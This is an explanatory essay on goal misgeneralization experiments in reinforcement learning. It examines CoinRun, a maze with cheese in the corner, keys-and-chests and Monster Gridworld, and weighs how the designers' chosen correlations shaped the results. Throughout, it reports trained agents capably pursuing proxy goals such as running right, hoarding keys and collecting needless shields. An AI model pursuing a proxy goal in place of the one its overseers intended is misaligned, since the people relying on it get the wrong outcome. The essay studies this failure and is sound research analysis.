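# Goal misgeneralization experiments and the correlations their designers chose

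## How a correctly rewarded agent can learn the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training correctly rewarded. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Once a neural network had learned to play well, the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere in the level. The network still steered the character capably past the enemies, but it usually went past the coin too and continued to the right-hand end.

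Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) reported this behaviour in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, among what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of the failure. The scoring was correct, since the game rewarded only coins throughout training. But the coin lay at the end of every training level, so an agent seeking coins would have made much the same moves as one trying to reach the end. The experimenters chose that arrangement, and how much we can learn from the result about learning systems in general depends on how we judge their choice.

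### Rewards, policies and levels

In reinforcement learning a system learns by trial and error. At each step the agent (the usual word for the learning system, here a network that controls the game character) receives an observation, which in CoinRun is the picture on the screen. It takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions given what the agent observes. The designers write a reward function $R$, and training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return:

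$$V^R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes early reward worth slightly more than late reward. During training, the CoinRun network receives only the values of $R$ for situations the agent has visited, not the formula for $R$.

Langosco and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second output of the network that estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. Training shifts the actor towards actions that are better according to those estimates.

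Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun because researchers commonly trained and tested agents on the same game environments, which gave little insight into whether the agents could play anything else. A program generates each CoinRun level from a single number, so there are billions of possible levels, and experimenters can train on some and test on others. Cobbe and colleagues still found noticeable overfitting with 16,000 training levels. Their training and test levels came from the same distribution, because the same generator produced both with the same settings, and it always put the coin at the far right. Such a test measures whether an agent can cope with new obstacles, but not whether it is after the coin or the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end,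 then changed the generator so that the coin's location differed in the test levels.

Chance also affects which goal an agent learns. A random seed is the number that sets the random elements of a training run, such as the network's starting weights and the levels it samples. If two runs differ only in their random seed, any difference in their results is due to chance.

In this literature a goal is simply a reward function, whether or not anything inside the network represents it. The intended goal is the one that the training reward expresses (collect the coin). A proxy goal earns the same or nearly the same reward in training (reach the end of the level). Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, sort levels by whether they can tell the two apart. Write $R$ for the intended goal and $\tilde R$ for the proxy. A level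 $\theta$ is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

If a level does not distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, so an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses no reward there. In a distinguishing level, that agent earns less reward than one that perfectly pursues the intended goal. Two goals are tied if no training level distinguishes them, as with "coin" and "end" in the standard CoinRun levels.

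### Two definitions of the failure

Langosco and colleagues contrast the intended objective with the behavioural objective, the reward that the agent appears to optimize in the new environment. They say goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent gets low reward at test because it continues to act capably but towards a different objective. Identifying the behavioural objective is hard because any sequence of moves is optimal for some reward function, such as one that rewards exactly those moves.

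They give the phrase meaning with a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). *Agents and Devices* starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some systems by their mechanics and others by their aims. Newtonian physics predicts a falling stone's path more easily than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. A network that plays the board game Go well is much easier to describe by its aim of winning than by its long list of weights.

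The formal version compares two explanations of an observed path $\tau$. One treats the system as an agent with some unknown goal $R$, the other as a device $d$, a fixed rule from inputs to outputs:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The sum for $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ runs over candidate goals. Each term is the probability of the path if the system were pursuing that goal with occasional mistakes, multiplied by the goal's prior probability $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. The sum for $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ weights candidate devices in the same way. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low test reward together with $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over the test paths. Bayes' rule also gives a ranking of the goals the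 agent might be pursuing.

They tested the definition in a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of path. Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean the explanation fits better.

| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
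| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly separates the misdirected path from the incompetent one, but the experimenters scripted these paths rather than taking them from a trained network. Langosco and colleagues concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments, and they did not run it on CoinRun. Instead, they proposed a plausible proxy goal for CoinRun and checked that the behaviour fitted it.

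The verdict also depends on the observer's priors, which Orseau and colleagues emphasise by calling their definition relative. One of their systems turned right whenever it met a wall, and the calculation heavily favoured "device" (20.09 against 45.55 on the same kind of scale). But the only candidate goals were four coloured balloons, so avoiding walls, which an onlooker might see as the system's goal, was not tested. A sceptic could raise a similar doubt about CoinRun, where "keep going right and jump when something is in the way" is arguably as much a reflex as a goal.

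Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, wanted a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if one can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training from scratch. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, one can view the behaviour as doing that task well. Goal misgeneralization then requires three things of the test setting:

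- the model is capable of what the intended goal demands,
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal,
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues add a requirement of capability to the earlier definition by Langosco and colleagues. Suppose the test coin is on a high ledge, reachable only by a series of jumps that no training level required, and the trained network would need about as much practice to master those jumps as an untrained one. The agent runs to the right-hand end, as always. Its reward is low and its path is plainly directed at something, so this is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition. Under Shah and colleagues' definition it is a failure of capability, because an agent that did pursue the coin would not have got it either. In the actual experiment the test coins were in accessible places, so the two definitions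 probably agree about it. Shah and colleagues set no fixed threshold for how quickly an agent must learn a task to count as capable of it, and they call their account of capability provisional.

### Wrong rewards and plain incompetence

If the designers of the coin game had wanted coins but had written a reward for reaching the end, the trained agent would still run past a displaced coin. That failure is usually called reward misspecification or specification gaming. The test score separates it from goal misgeneralization, because this agent would score well on the reward as written, whereas a goal-misgeneralizing agent scores badly on it. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, likewise distinguish specification gaming, which exploits a poor choice of reward, from goal misgeneralization, which can happen when the choice was sound.

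A sound reward must also be correct in situations outside training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward remains reliable in distinguishing levels, and they note that real reward functions may go wrong in these corner cases. The assumption is harmless in CoinRun because rewarding the agent for reaching the coin is correct wherever the coin is. In messier tasks, it may be harder to tell whether a failure comes from a faulty reward or from goal misgeneralization.

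In a capability failure, an agent acts incompetently instead of competently pursuing the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated landscape. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. It failed to generalize, but its behaviour gives no grounds for attributing a wrong goal to it. The distinction matters because a stuck agent tends to receive a reward near zero, while the same agent accumulated large penalties when it skilfully followed a partner that led it to the wrong spheres.

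### Why the training data leave the goal open

Training is underspecified when many different solutions do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution but may behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this as common in machine learning and compares it to an underdetermined equation. For example, $x + y = 10$ has infinitely many solutions and gives no basis for choosing among them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. In applications from medical imaging to language processing, the models matched on ordinary test data but diverged on specially designed stress tests.

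D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the training data favour the wrong feature. For example, doctors draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and the marks may carry information that the rest of the photograph lacks, in which case the best possible predictor on such photographs has to use the ink. In the standard CoinRun levels, by contrast, an agent that sought the coin would have collected full reward in training, but the reward did not distinguish that goal from the wrong one.

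An inductive bias is anything that favours one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. The idea dates back at least to 1980, when Mitchell defined it, in a passage quoted by Gordon and desJardins, as any basis for choosing a generalization "other than strict consistency with the instances". In a deep learning system, the possible sources include the design of the network, the form of its observations and the training algorithm. Chance can also determine which solution an agent learns, and training agents with different random seeds helps to distinguish chance from bias. Goals that vary from seed to seed indicate chance, while nearly all agents pursuing the same goal indicates a systematic cause. Langosco and colleagues report that the failures in their experiments were consistent across multiple random seeds.

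A similar ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and treated the resulting ambiguity as a key issue. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Some of the ambiguity is trivial, since doubling every reward does not change which policy is best. Langosco and colleagues explain that the troublesome ambiguity comes from reward functions that agree on the situations observed but would require different behaviour in others.

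Shah and colleagues give a small example that one can check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices by giving weights to cost, number of stops and night travel, which we can write $c$, $s$ and $n$. In the two choices it has seen, Alice took a non-stop night flight over alternatives with one stop. Those choices require only that

$$3c \ge s, \qquad n \ge c + s, \qquad c + n \ge s$$

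Alice's real weights, $(c, s, n) = (-1, -5, -3)$, satisfy all three conditions. She dislikes expense, stops and night flights. The weights $(1, -5, 2)$, which describe someone who enjoys expensive night flights, also satisfy them. Alice's strong dislike of stops explains everything in the record, so the record barely constrains the other two weights. An assistant that learns the second set then books the worst flight available.

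The coin agent's training signal comes from the true reward rather than from someone else's choices, but it still covers only the situations that came up in training. An experimenter who watches the finished agent also sees only some situations. If the agent runs to the right-hand end of a level, it may have learned to move right or to go to the tall wall there, and the experimenter needs further tests to tell which.

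### Arranged failure or revealed bias

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a correctly rewarded agent can end up pursuing a proxy goal, which goal a given learner tends to acquire when several fit the training rewards, and how often the failure occurs when nobody has arranged for it. Evidence on one need not bear on the others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for instance, say that their formal treatment characterizes the possibility of the failure and does not model inductive bias. Shah and colleagues say that their framework does not predict whether training will yield the intended goal or the unintended one.

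The simplest sceptical objection is that the experimenters arranged the failure. On this view, they put the coin at the end of every training level, moved it for the test, and said afterwards that the coin was the goal, though the network had no evidence from which to learn this. Shah and colleagues partly agree, writing that they deliberately designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples are little evidence of how likely it is in practice.

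The opposing position is that the agent's choice of goal reveals a bias in the learner. A tie in the training data explains why the network could learn either goal, but explaining why it learns one rather than the other requires looking at the learner. Brown and Young (2026) did this on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, using more than 100 different training histories, and then offered them pairs of objects in combinations they had never met. Training had not specified which object the agents should choose, but their choices were still coherent. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would pick more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The shape of the training goal generally carried over more strongly than its colour.

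## CoinRun and the maze with cheese in the corner

In two experiments by Langosco and colleagues, two goals coincided perfectly during training, so the reward could not have determined which one the agent learned. In CoinRun, the goals were getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. In a maze where a mouse has to find a piece of cheese, they were reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. CoinRun already had the coin at the end of the level, but the researchers moved the cheese into the corner themselves.

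### How the coin came to lie at the end

In a 2018 paper about overfitting, Cobbe and colleagues introduced CoinRun, which places the coin at the far right of every level, whatever the difficulty. They wanted a game that existing algorithms could master given enough levels and training, and they regarded its simplicity as an advantage for measuring generalization. Their level generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear.

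Cobbe and colleagues also built a sister game without this regularity, CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins at random over the platforms of a larger level. Each coin earns a reward of 1, and collecting them all earns another 9. The episode (one attempt at a level) continues until the agent has all the coins, dies or runs out of time. An agent that only ran to the right would miss coins, and the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps. The game was also much harder to learn. Each agent trained for 2 billion time steps, about eight times as many as for CoinRun, and training had still not fully converged. The single coin at the end of CoinRun's levels therefore looks like a by-product of keeping the game easy.

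CoinRun later became the first game in Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, presented the suite as a way to measure whether agents learn skills or memorize particular levels. The program behind each game varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear, and an agent that masters a game must be robust "across all axes of variation". Those axes don't include features the program never varies, such as the coin's position in CoinRun.

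Langosco and colleagues kept this arrangement for training, with the coin next to a wall and worth 10 points, and trained the agent for 200 million time steps. They moved the coin only in the test, to a random accessible place, and the agent generally carried on to the end of the level. They knew what CoinRun's levels had in common when they chose it, but people studying something else had created the correlation.

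### A corner chosen for the purpose

For the maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues changed the training levels instead of the test levels. In the ordinary Procgen maze, the cheese lies at a random spot, so an agent has to look for it to do well. Following an idea from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, they always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. They then tested the agent with the cheese in random places. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner.

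For the maze experiment, the safety researchers added the correlation to the training levels, then tested the agent on the unmodified benchmark. An objection that the experimenters arranged the failure would apply more directly to the maze than to CoinRun.

The maze result has another advantage over CoinRun, because no simple reflex would get a mouse through a maze. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, a standard way to connect all the squares without loops, so a wrong turn leads to a dead end and the route to the corner differs from level to level. An agent that reliably reaches the corner has to choose its turns based on how to get there. "Go to the upper right corner" describes that behaviour much more briefly than any list of moves.

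Abdel Sadek and colleagues later rebuilt the corner maze and measured the proxy goal directly. They scored agents with a second reward function, never used in training, that gave 1 point the first time the mouse reached the corner. A low score for cheese could mean that the mouse was lost, but a high score for reaching the corner in the same mazes would show that it could still find its way. The researchers conclude that their trained agents could still distinguish levels well enough to pursue the proxy.

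Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment in which an object's colour and shape, instead of its place, identify the goal.

### What the agent never sees when the level ends at the coin

CoinRun's rules strengthen the correlation between the goals. Touching the coin ends the episode, so the agent is never at the end of a training level with the coin gone.

Suppose the game continued after the character took the coin. The training images would then include the end wall with a coin, followed by reward, and the same wall without a coin, followed by no reward. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, could predict both outcomes correctly only by using the coin. In the real game, images of the wall without a coin don't occur, so a critic that relies only on the wall makes no errors that training could correct.

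A little arithmetic shows how complete the tie is. If the agent is $k$ steps from the coin and survives, its discounted return is about

$$V = 10\,\gamma^{k}$$

With $\gamma = 0.999$, the value is about 9.5 at 50 steps from the coin and about 6.1 at 500 steps. Cobbe and colleagues give roughly this range of steps for the length of a well-played level. Because the coin is next to the wall, $k$ is also the number of steps to the end of the level, so a critic that has learned to estimate the distance to the wall outputs practically the same values as one that estimates the distance to the coin.

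Letting the game continue would probably help the actor, the part that chooses the moves, less. Once the coin is gone, no action earns a reward, so training doesn't favor one move over another. The actor needs levels in which going for the coin and going right require different moves. CoinRun-Platforms has such levels, and Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in a small share of ordinary CoinRun training levels greatly reduces the failure.

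The same rule makes the test results hard to interpret. When the character touches a displaced coin, the episode ends with full reward, so we can't see whether the agent would have kept running. It may have gone out of its way for the coin, or the coin may have been in its path. Because the character has to cross the level from left to right anyway, it will touch many coins by accident. We can therefore infer little about the agent's goal from a raw score unless we know how many coins an indifferent agent would collect.

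### How much the coin still matters to the agent

Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun measurements are less clear-cut than their own summary and many later accounts suggest. The researchers write that the agent generally ignores the coin completely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly says that the agent "ignores the coin and goes to the end of the level regardless".

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" counted a test episode as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. It compared the agent's failure rate with that of a policy that ignores the coin and picks it up only by accident. The trained agent failed less often than this policy would, even when every training level had the coin at the end.

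The agent may have kept a weak tendency to touch coins alongside its stronger tendency to go right, since every successful training episode had ended with the character touching a coin. Another possible explanation is that seeing a coin in an odd place sometimes confused the network and left the character stuck. An episode counts towards the failure rate only if the agent reaches the end, so this would lower the rate without the agent collecting any more coins. Langosco and colleagues report the gap but do not explain it.

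Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the same amount of training (100,000 levels and 200 million steps) and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A scripted policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, so its success rate is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

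Unlike the invisible coin, this baseline removes the agent's skill as well as its interest in coins. Suppose the natural route to the right passes through the coin in 60 levels out of 100. A skilled agent with no interest in coins collects all 60. A clumsy agent on the same route falls into a pit or hits an enemy before the coin in 5 of those levels, so it collects 55. That gap of 5 comes entirely from the difference in skill. The invisible-coin comparison is meant to avoid this problem by hiding the coin without changing the agent's skill, so any remaining gap is better evidence of an interest in coins.

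Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and to keep from getting stuck. With 50,000 test levels, the sampling error on the percentage is only about 0.2 points, so luck in the choice of levels does not explain the difference. But the figure comes from a single trained agent, and another random seed might have given a somewhat different result.

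The studies also score different things, since Langosco and colleagues count misses that end at the right-hand side and Armstrong and colleagues count coins. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their score is quite different from the earlier one, and say that one of the earlier experimenters confirmed the difference in baselines and considered their scoring method reasonable. The results do not contradict each other, because an agent can collect more coins than a clumsy policy and also miss fewer than a blind one. Neither comparison shows that the agent pursues coins nearly as skillfully as it crosses the level.

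Watching individual episodes helps where the percentages are ambiguous. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues show, the trained agent jumps over the coin, reaches the right-hand wall and keeps jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent trying to get the coin would be unlikely to do that. In another level, the agent stays on the left because monsters stand beyond the coin, and it reaches neither the coin nor the end. That looks more like a failure of capability, so the 41% of levels in which the agent didn't get the coin do not all show the same kind of failure.

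Armstrong and colleagues were promoting a product, a proprietary algorithm that uses unlabelled test levels to generate several candidate rewards. Their lead author works at a company, Aligned AI. After a person picked the correct candidate, the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps and then collected 71.70% of the coins. The claim that this solves goal misgeneralization goes well beyond the evidence from one game. But the result is relevant to the capability requirement in Shah and colleagues' definition. The extra training was one two-thousandth of the standard agent's training and still produced a clear improvement, so at least some of the coins that the standard agent missed were within its reach, or nearly so.

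Shah and colleagues replicated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and gave the network a memory of earlier frames, which Langosco and colleagues' network lacked. They trained on far more levels, almost 100 million. They could set the coin's horizontal position, and the program dropped the coin from there until it landed on something solid. They trained ten agents with different random seeds and evaluated each on 1,000 episodes. As in the original experiment, agents trained with the coin at the end typically ran past a coin in the middle of the level.

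Shah and colleagues then made the coin invisible and tested the same agents again, and the rewards were nearly identical. Because the agents had the same skills in both tests and differed only in whether they could see the coin, Shah and colleagues infer that they collected coins only by accident. This is stronger evidence of indifference than a comparison with a scripted policy. It does not explain why the agent trained by Langosco and colleagues beat its own invisible-coin baseline, since the two studies used different algorithms, networks, numbers of levels and coin placements. "Ignores the coin" seems almost literally true of the agents that Shah and colleagues trained, but slightly exaggerated for the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained.

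### Right, wall or coin

If the agent is not pursuing the coin, it may have learned either "move right" or "go to the wall", since both fit the training rewards. Langosco and colleagues tried to tell these apart and got different answers for the critic and the actor.

Langosco and colleagues compared the values the critic assigned to 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also made attribution maps, which show how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the value estimate. In these maps, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They caution that the sign of an effect is often hard to interpret and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

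An earlier study gives a reason for that caution. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network on the original CoinRun for about 2 billion steps, ten times as long, and found that coins influenced its value estimate. One pattern they found inside the network responded to coins, and others to short and long left-facing walls. In one episode, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin.

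So a network trained on ordinary CoinRun can detect coins and raise its estimate when one appears, but it may not do so when the coin is in a new place. The false coin happened to be next to a wall, as real coins always were, and the network may have learned to respond to the coin and wall together. The increase was also small, perhaps because an agent already at 95% has little room to rise. An average over 950 images could miss an effect of that size, especially if it appeared only in certain surroundings.

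jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an early report of the CoinRun and maze experiments, looked into this. They put the network that Hilton and colleagues had published into levels with displaced coins, and it ran to the end of the level unless it bumped into the coin on the way. This is useful evidence, because other people had trained that network for another purpose. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the attribution tools to the new levels, the coin generally no longer had a positive influence on the value. Nor did they find any pattern in the network that picked out coins regardless of their surroundings. They called this part of the analysis somewhat inconclusive.

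Jacob Hilton accepted in a comment that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But he pointed out that his network came from the original CoinRun, while the test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, so more had changed than the coin's position. He also noted that the analysis had selected its patterns using the new levels, so it could have missed the old coin pattern if that pattern was still there with a weaker effect. The evidence that the critic gives great weight to the end of the level is solid, but it is less certain whether the critic gives the coin no weight or, in the right setting, a little.

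In a simpler test of the actor, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, so that the agent could pass through it into space that no training level had contained. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or turn back after overshooting. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued to the right and went through. If the cases are independent, this result makes it unlikely that the agent would stop more than about 3% of the time.

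In the typical episode that Langosco and colleagues show, the critic's value estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would normally have been, but the actor then left that spot. They conclude that the actor had learned "move right" and the critic "move to the wall", and they describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

The actor could depart from the critic that had trained it because, once training is over, the actor chooses moves without using the critic. During training, a move to the right brought the character closer to both the wall and the coin, and the episode ended when it reached them. The actor therefore never had to learn to stop at the wall, and the critic had no experience from which to learn the value of the space beyond it.

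Langosco and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different inductive biases in the actor and the critic. The difference may arise partly because each learns the cue that makes its own task easiest. The critic has to output a higher value as success gets closer, so it needs a visible sign of the distance to the end, and a tall wall is a good one. The actor only has to choose a button, and in CoinRun "right" is a good choice almost everywhere. This explanation fits the observations, but the researchers did not test it, as they could have by training on levels that end without a wall.

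The permeable wall experiment rules out the wall as the actor's destination. The ordinary test with a displaced coin could not do this, because an actor heading for the wall and one moving right would both run to the end of the level. The experiment does not settle how goal-like the actor's behaviour is, since an agent that wants to be as far right as possible would pass through the wall, and so would one that has only learned to press "right" out of habit.

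Cobbe and colleagues had placed the coin at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues decided to break that correlation. Neither group chose whether the agent would learn "move right" or "reach the wall", both of which fitted the training levels. Anyone who knew only the level design could have predicted that an agent might ignore the coin, but not that its actor would run through the wall while its critic put the highest value on stopping there, because that depended on the learner.

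## Keys and chests, monsters and trees: cases where the goals are not fully tied

In CoinRun and the corner maze, an agent could pursue the proxy goal throughout training without losing any reward. Researchers have also found goal misgeneralization in environments where the reward partly separates the proxy goal from the intended one. In these environments, agents hoard keys, keep picking up shields they no longer need, and cut down the last tree.

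### From a proposal to a trained agent

Langosco and colleagues based their keys-and-chests game on a 2019 suggestion by Matthew Barnett. The agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and opening chests by stepping on them. Opening a chest requires a key and uses it up. Only opening a chest earns reward, so collecting keys is an instrumental goal, worth pursuing only as a means to opening chests.

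Barnett proposed training the agent where chests are plentiful and keys are scarce. The agent would hardly need to look for chests, because it would nearly always run into one on the way to the next key. Barnett hoped it would learn the simple goal of collecting as many keys as possible. In a maze with many keys and few chests, it would then spend its time gathering keys it could not use. Barnett compared this to the human appetite for calories, which was useful when food was scarce and persists now that it isn't.

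One commenter doubted that the experiment would produce the failure if the agent could see the whole maze. Such an agent could easily learn the best routine, going to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, which would still earn full reward when keys became plentiful. The commenter thought the failure more likely if the agent saw only the five-by-five patch around it, since it would then learn to grab any key that came into view. Another commenter warned that key collecting would not show that the network was searching internally for ways to reach a goal, because a very simple policy might behave the same way.

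Langosco and colleagues adapted the game from Heist, one of the Procgen games. They trained the agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It still opened chests, so Barnett's prediction was only partly right. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

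The game displays the agent's keys in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those displayed keys, leaving the remaining chests closed. This is evidence that pictures of keys attracted it, but it also looks like a failure of perception, since the agent treated keys it already had as keys it could pick up. Chests were plentiful in training, so the agent probably never held many keys for long and had little practice at ignoring the keys in its inventory.

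Abdel Sadek and colleagues removed this source of confusion when they rebuilt the game in 2025. Their agent sees the entire maze as a stack of grids, one for each kind of object and one for the inventory. Agents trained almost entirely on mazes with few keys still misgeneralized, and the failure persisted until roughly a tenth of the training levels had many keys. A full view of the maze therefore doesn't protect against misgeneralization in the way the commenter expected.

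Abdel Sadek and colleagues had difficulty writing down a proxy goal for this game, so they measured the average number of keys the agent carried. The test levels have at most three chests within reach, so an agent that carries more than three keys is probably giving keys too much priority. The agents that earned little from chests in these levels tended to carry more keys, which suggests that they could still find their way around. Neither study reports the stricter check that Barnett had suggested, which compares the trained agent with two scripted ones, an ideal key collector and an ideal chest opener.

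### What a useless key costs

The 2025 version trains on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, where every key opens a chest. It tests on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, where seven keys are useless. Suppose that each useless key costs the agent 8 extra steps, or 56 in all. If the discount factor were 0.99, a chest opened after this detour would be worth

$$0.99^{56} \approx 0.57$$

of what it would have been worth without the detour. But both studies used a discount factor of 0.999, and $0.999^{56}$ is about 0.95. The same detour then costs only about 5% of a chest's value.

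Picking up a useless key carries no penalty of its own. The agent loses reward only through delay, so the size of the loss depends on numbers that the designer sets. The discount factor is one of them and the time limit is another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues end an episode after 128 steps, or earlier if the agent has opened as many chests as the level allows. If the agent opens chests at steps $s_1, s_2, s_3$, its return is

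$$\gamma^{s_1-1} + \gamma^{s_2-1} + \gamma^{s_3-1}$$

In a level where an efficient agent would open the three chests at steps 40, 60 and 80, a 56-step detour before the first chest would delay the openings to steps 96, 116 and 136, and the last would be too late. The table gives the key collector's return as a share of the efficient agent's.

| When the agent makes the detour | Time limit | Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.999 |
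|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first chest | None | 57% | 95% |
| Before the first chest | 128 steps | 42% | 64% |
| Before the last chest | None | 88% | 98% |
| Before the last chest | 128 steps | 73% | 67% |

With no discounting and no time limit, the agent could collect every key and still open every chest for full reward. Its hoarding would look the same, but those levels would no longer distinguish the goals.

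Langosco and colleagues describe an agent that collects all the keys before opening the last chest. In this example, doing so would reduce the agent's return by about 2% if there were no time limit. Yet they report that its return was much lower on the test levels than in training, and delay alone could hardly explain such a drop. The agent may have run out of time, got stuck trying to collect the keys shown in its inventory, or had fewer chests it could open. Langosco and colleagues do not separate these explanations, so the gap in return is a poor measure of how strongly the agent preferred keys.

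Delay also lowers the return in training, so the goals are not fully tied there. Suppose the agent holds one key in a straight corridor, with a chest 2 steps to its left, another key 4 steps to its right, and a second chest 5 steps to its right. If it goes left first, it opens the chests at steps 2 and 9. If it goes for the key first, it opens them at steps 5 and 12. At a discount factor of 0.999, the returns are about 1.991 and 1.985, so going for the key first lowers the return by 0.3%.

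Training only weakly discourages excessive key collecting here, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues call their training levels only "approximately" non-distinguishing. A short detour for an extra key can even be the best move if it speeds up the later chests enough. To find the best possible return in a single level, the researchers had a program compare 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Taking the keys and opening chests along the way is a much simpler rule, and it probably comes close to the best return in levels with few keys.

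### Shields after the monsters have gone

In keys and chests, the experimenters changed the mix of objects between training and test, but in *Monster Gridworld*, Shah and colleagues only let the same game run for longer. The 14-by-14 board starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Picking up a shield earns no points. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

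Shields are very useful at the start. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so it cannot simply outrun them. In one episode that Shah and colleagues show, an agent without a shield loses 4 points in three steps. It then picks up a shield and destroys a monster on the next step.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten random seeds for each length. They discarded the best and worst seed in each group and tested the other eight agents on 100 episodes of 200 steps each. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25-step episodes had hardly encountered a world without them. In the longer test episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters. The 25-step agents then kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps.

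The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random, so they were probably collecting the shields by chance as they walked over them.

The 25-step agents failed only partially. They took somewhat fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have, and Shah and colleagues place the agents' goal in the middle of a spectrum between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". The 25-step agent in Shah and colleagues' videos doesn't switch completely to apples either. The researchers label the main clips as cherry-picked and also provide randomly selected ones, but the averages over hundreds of episodes are better evidence than either set of clips.

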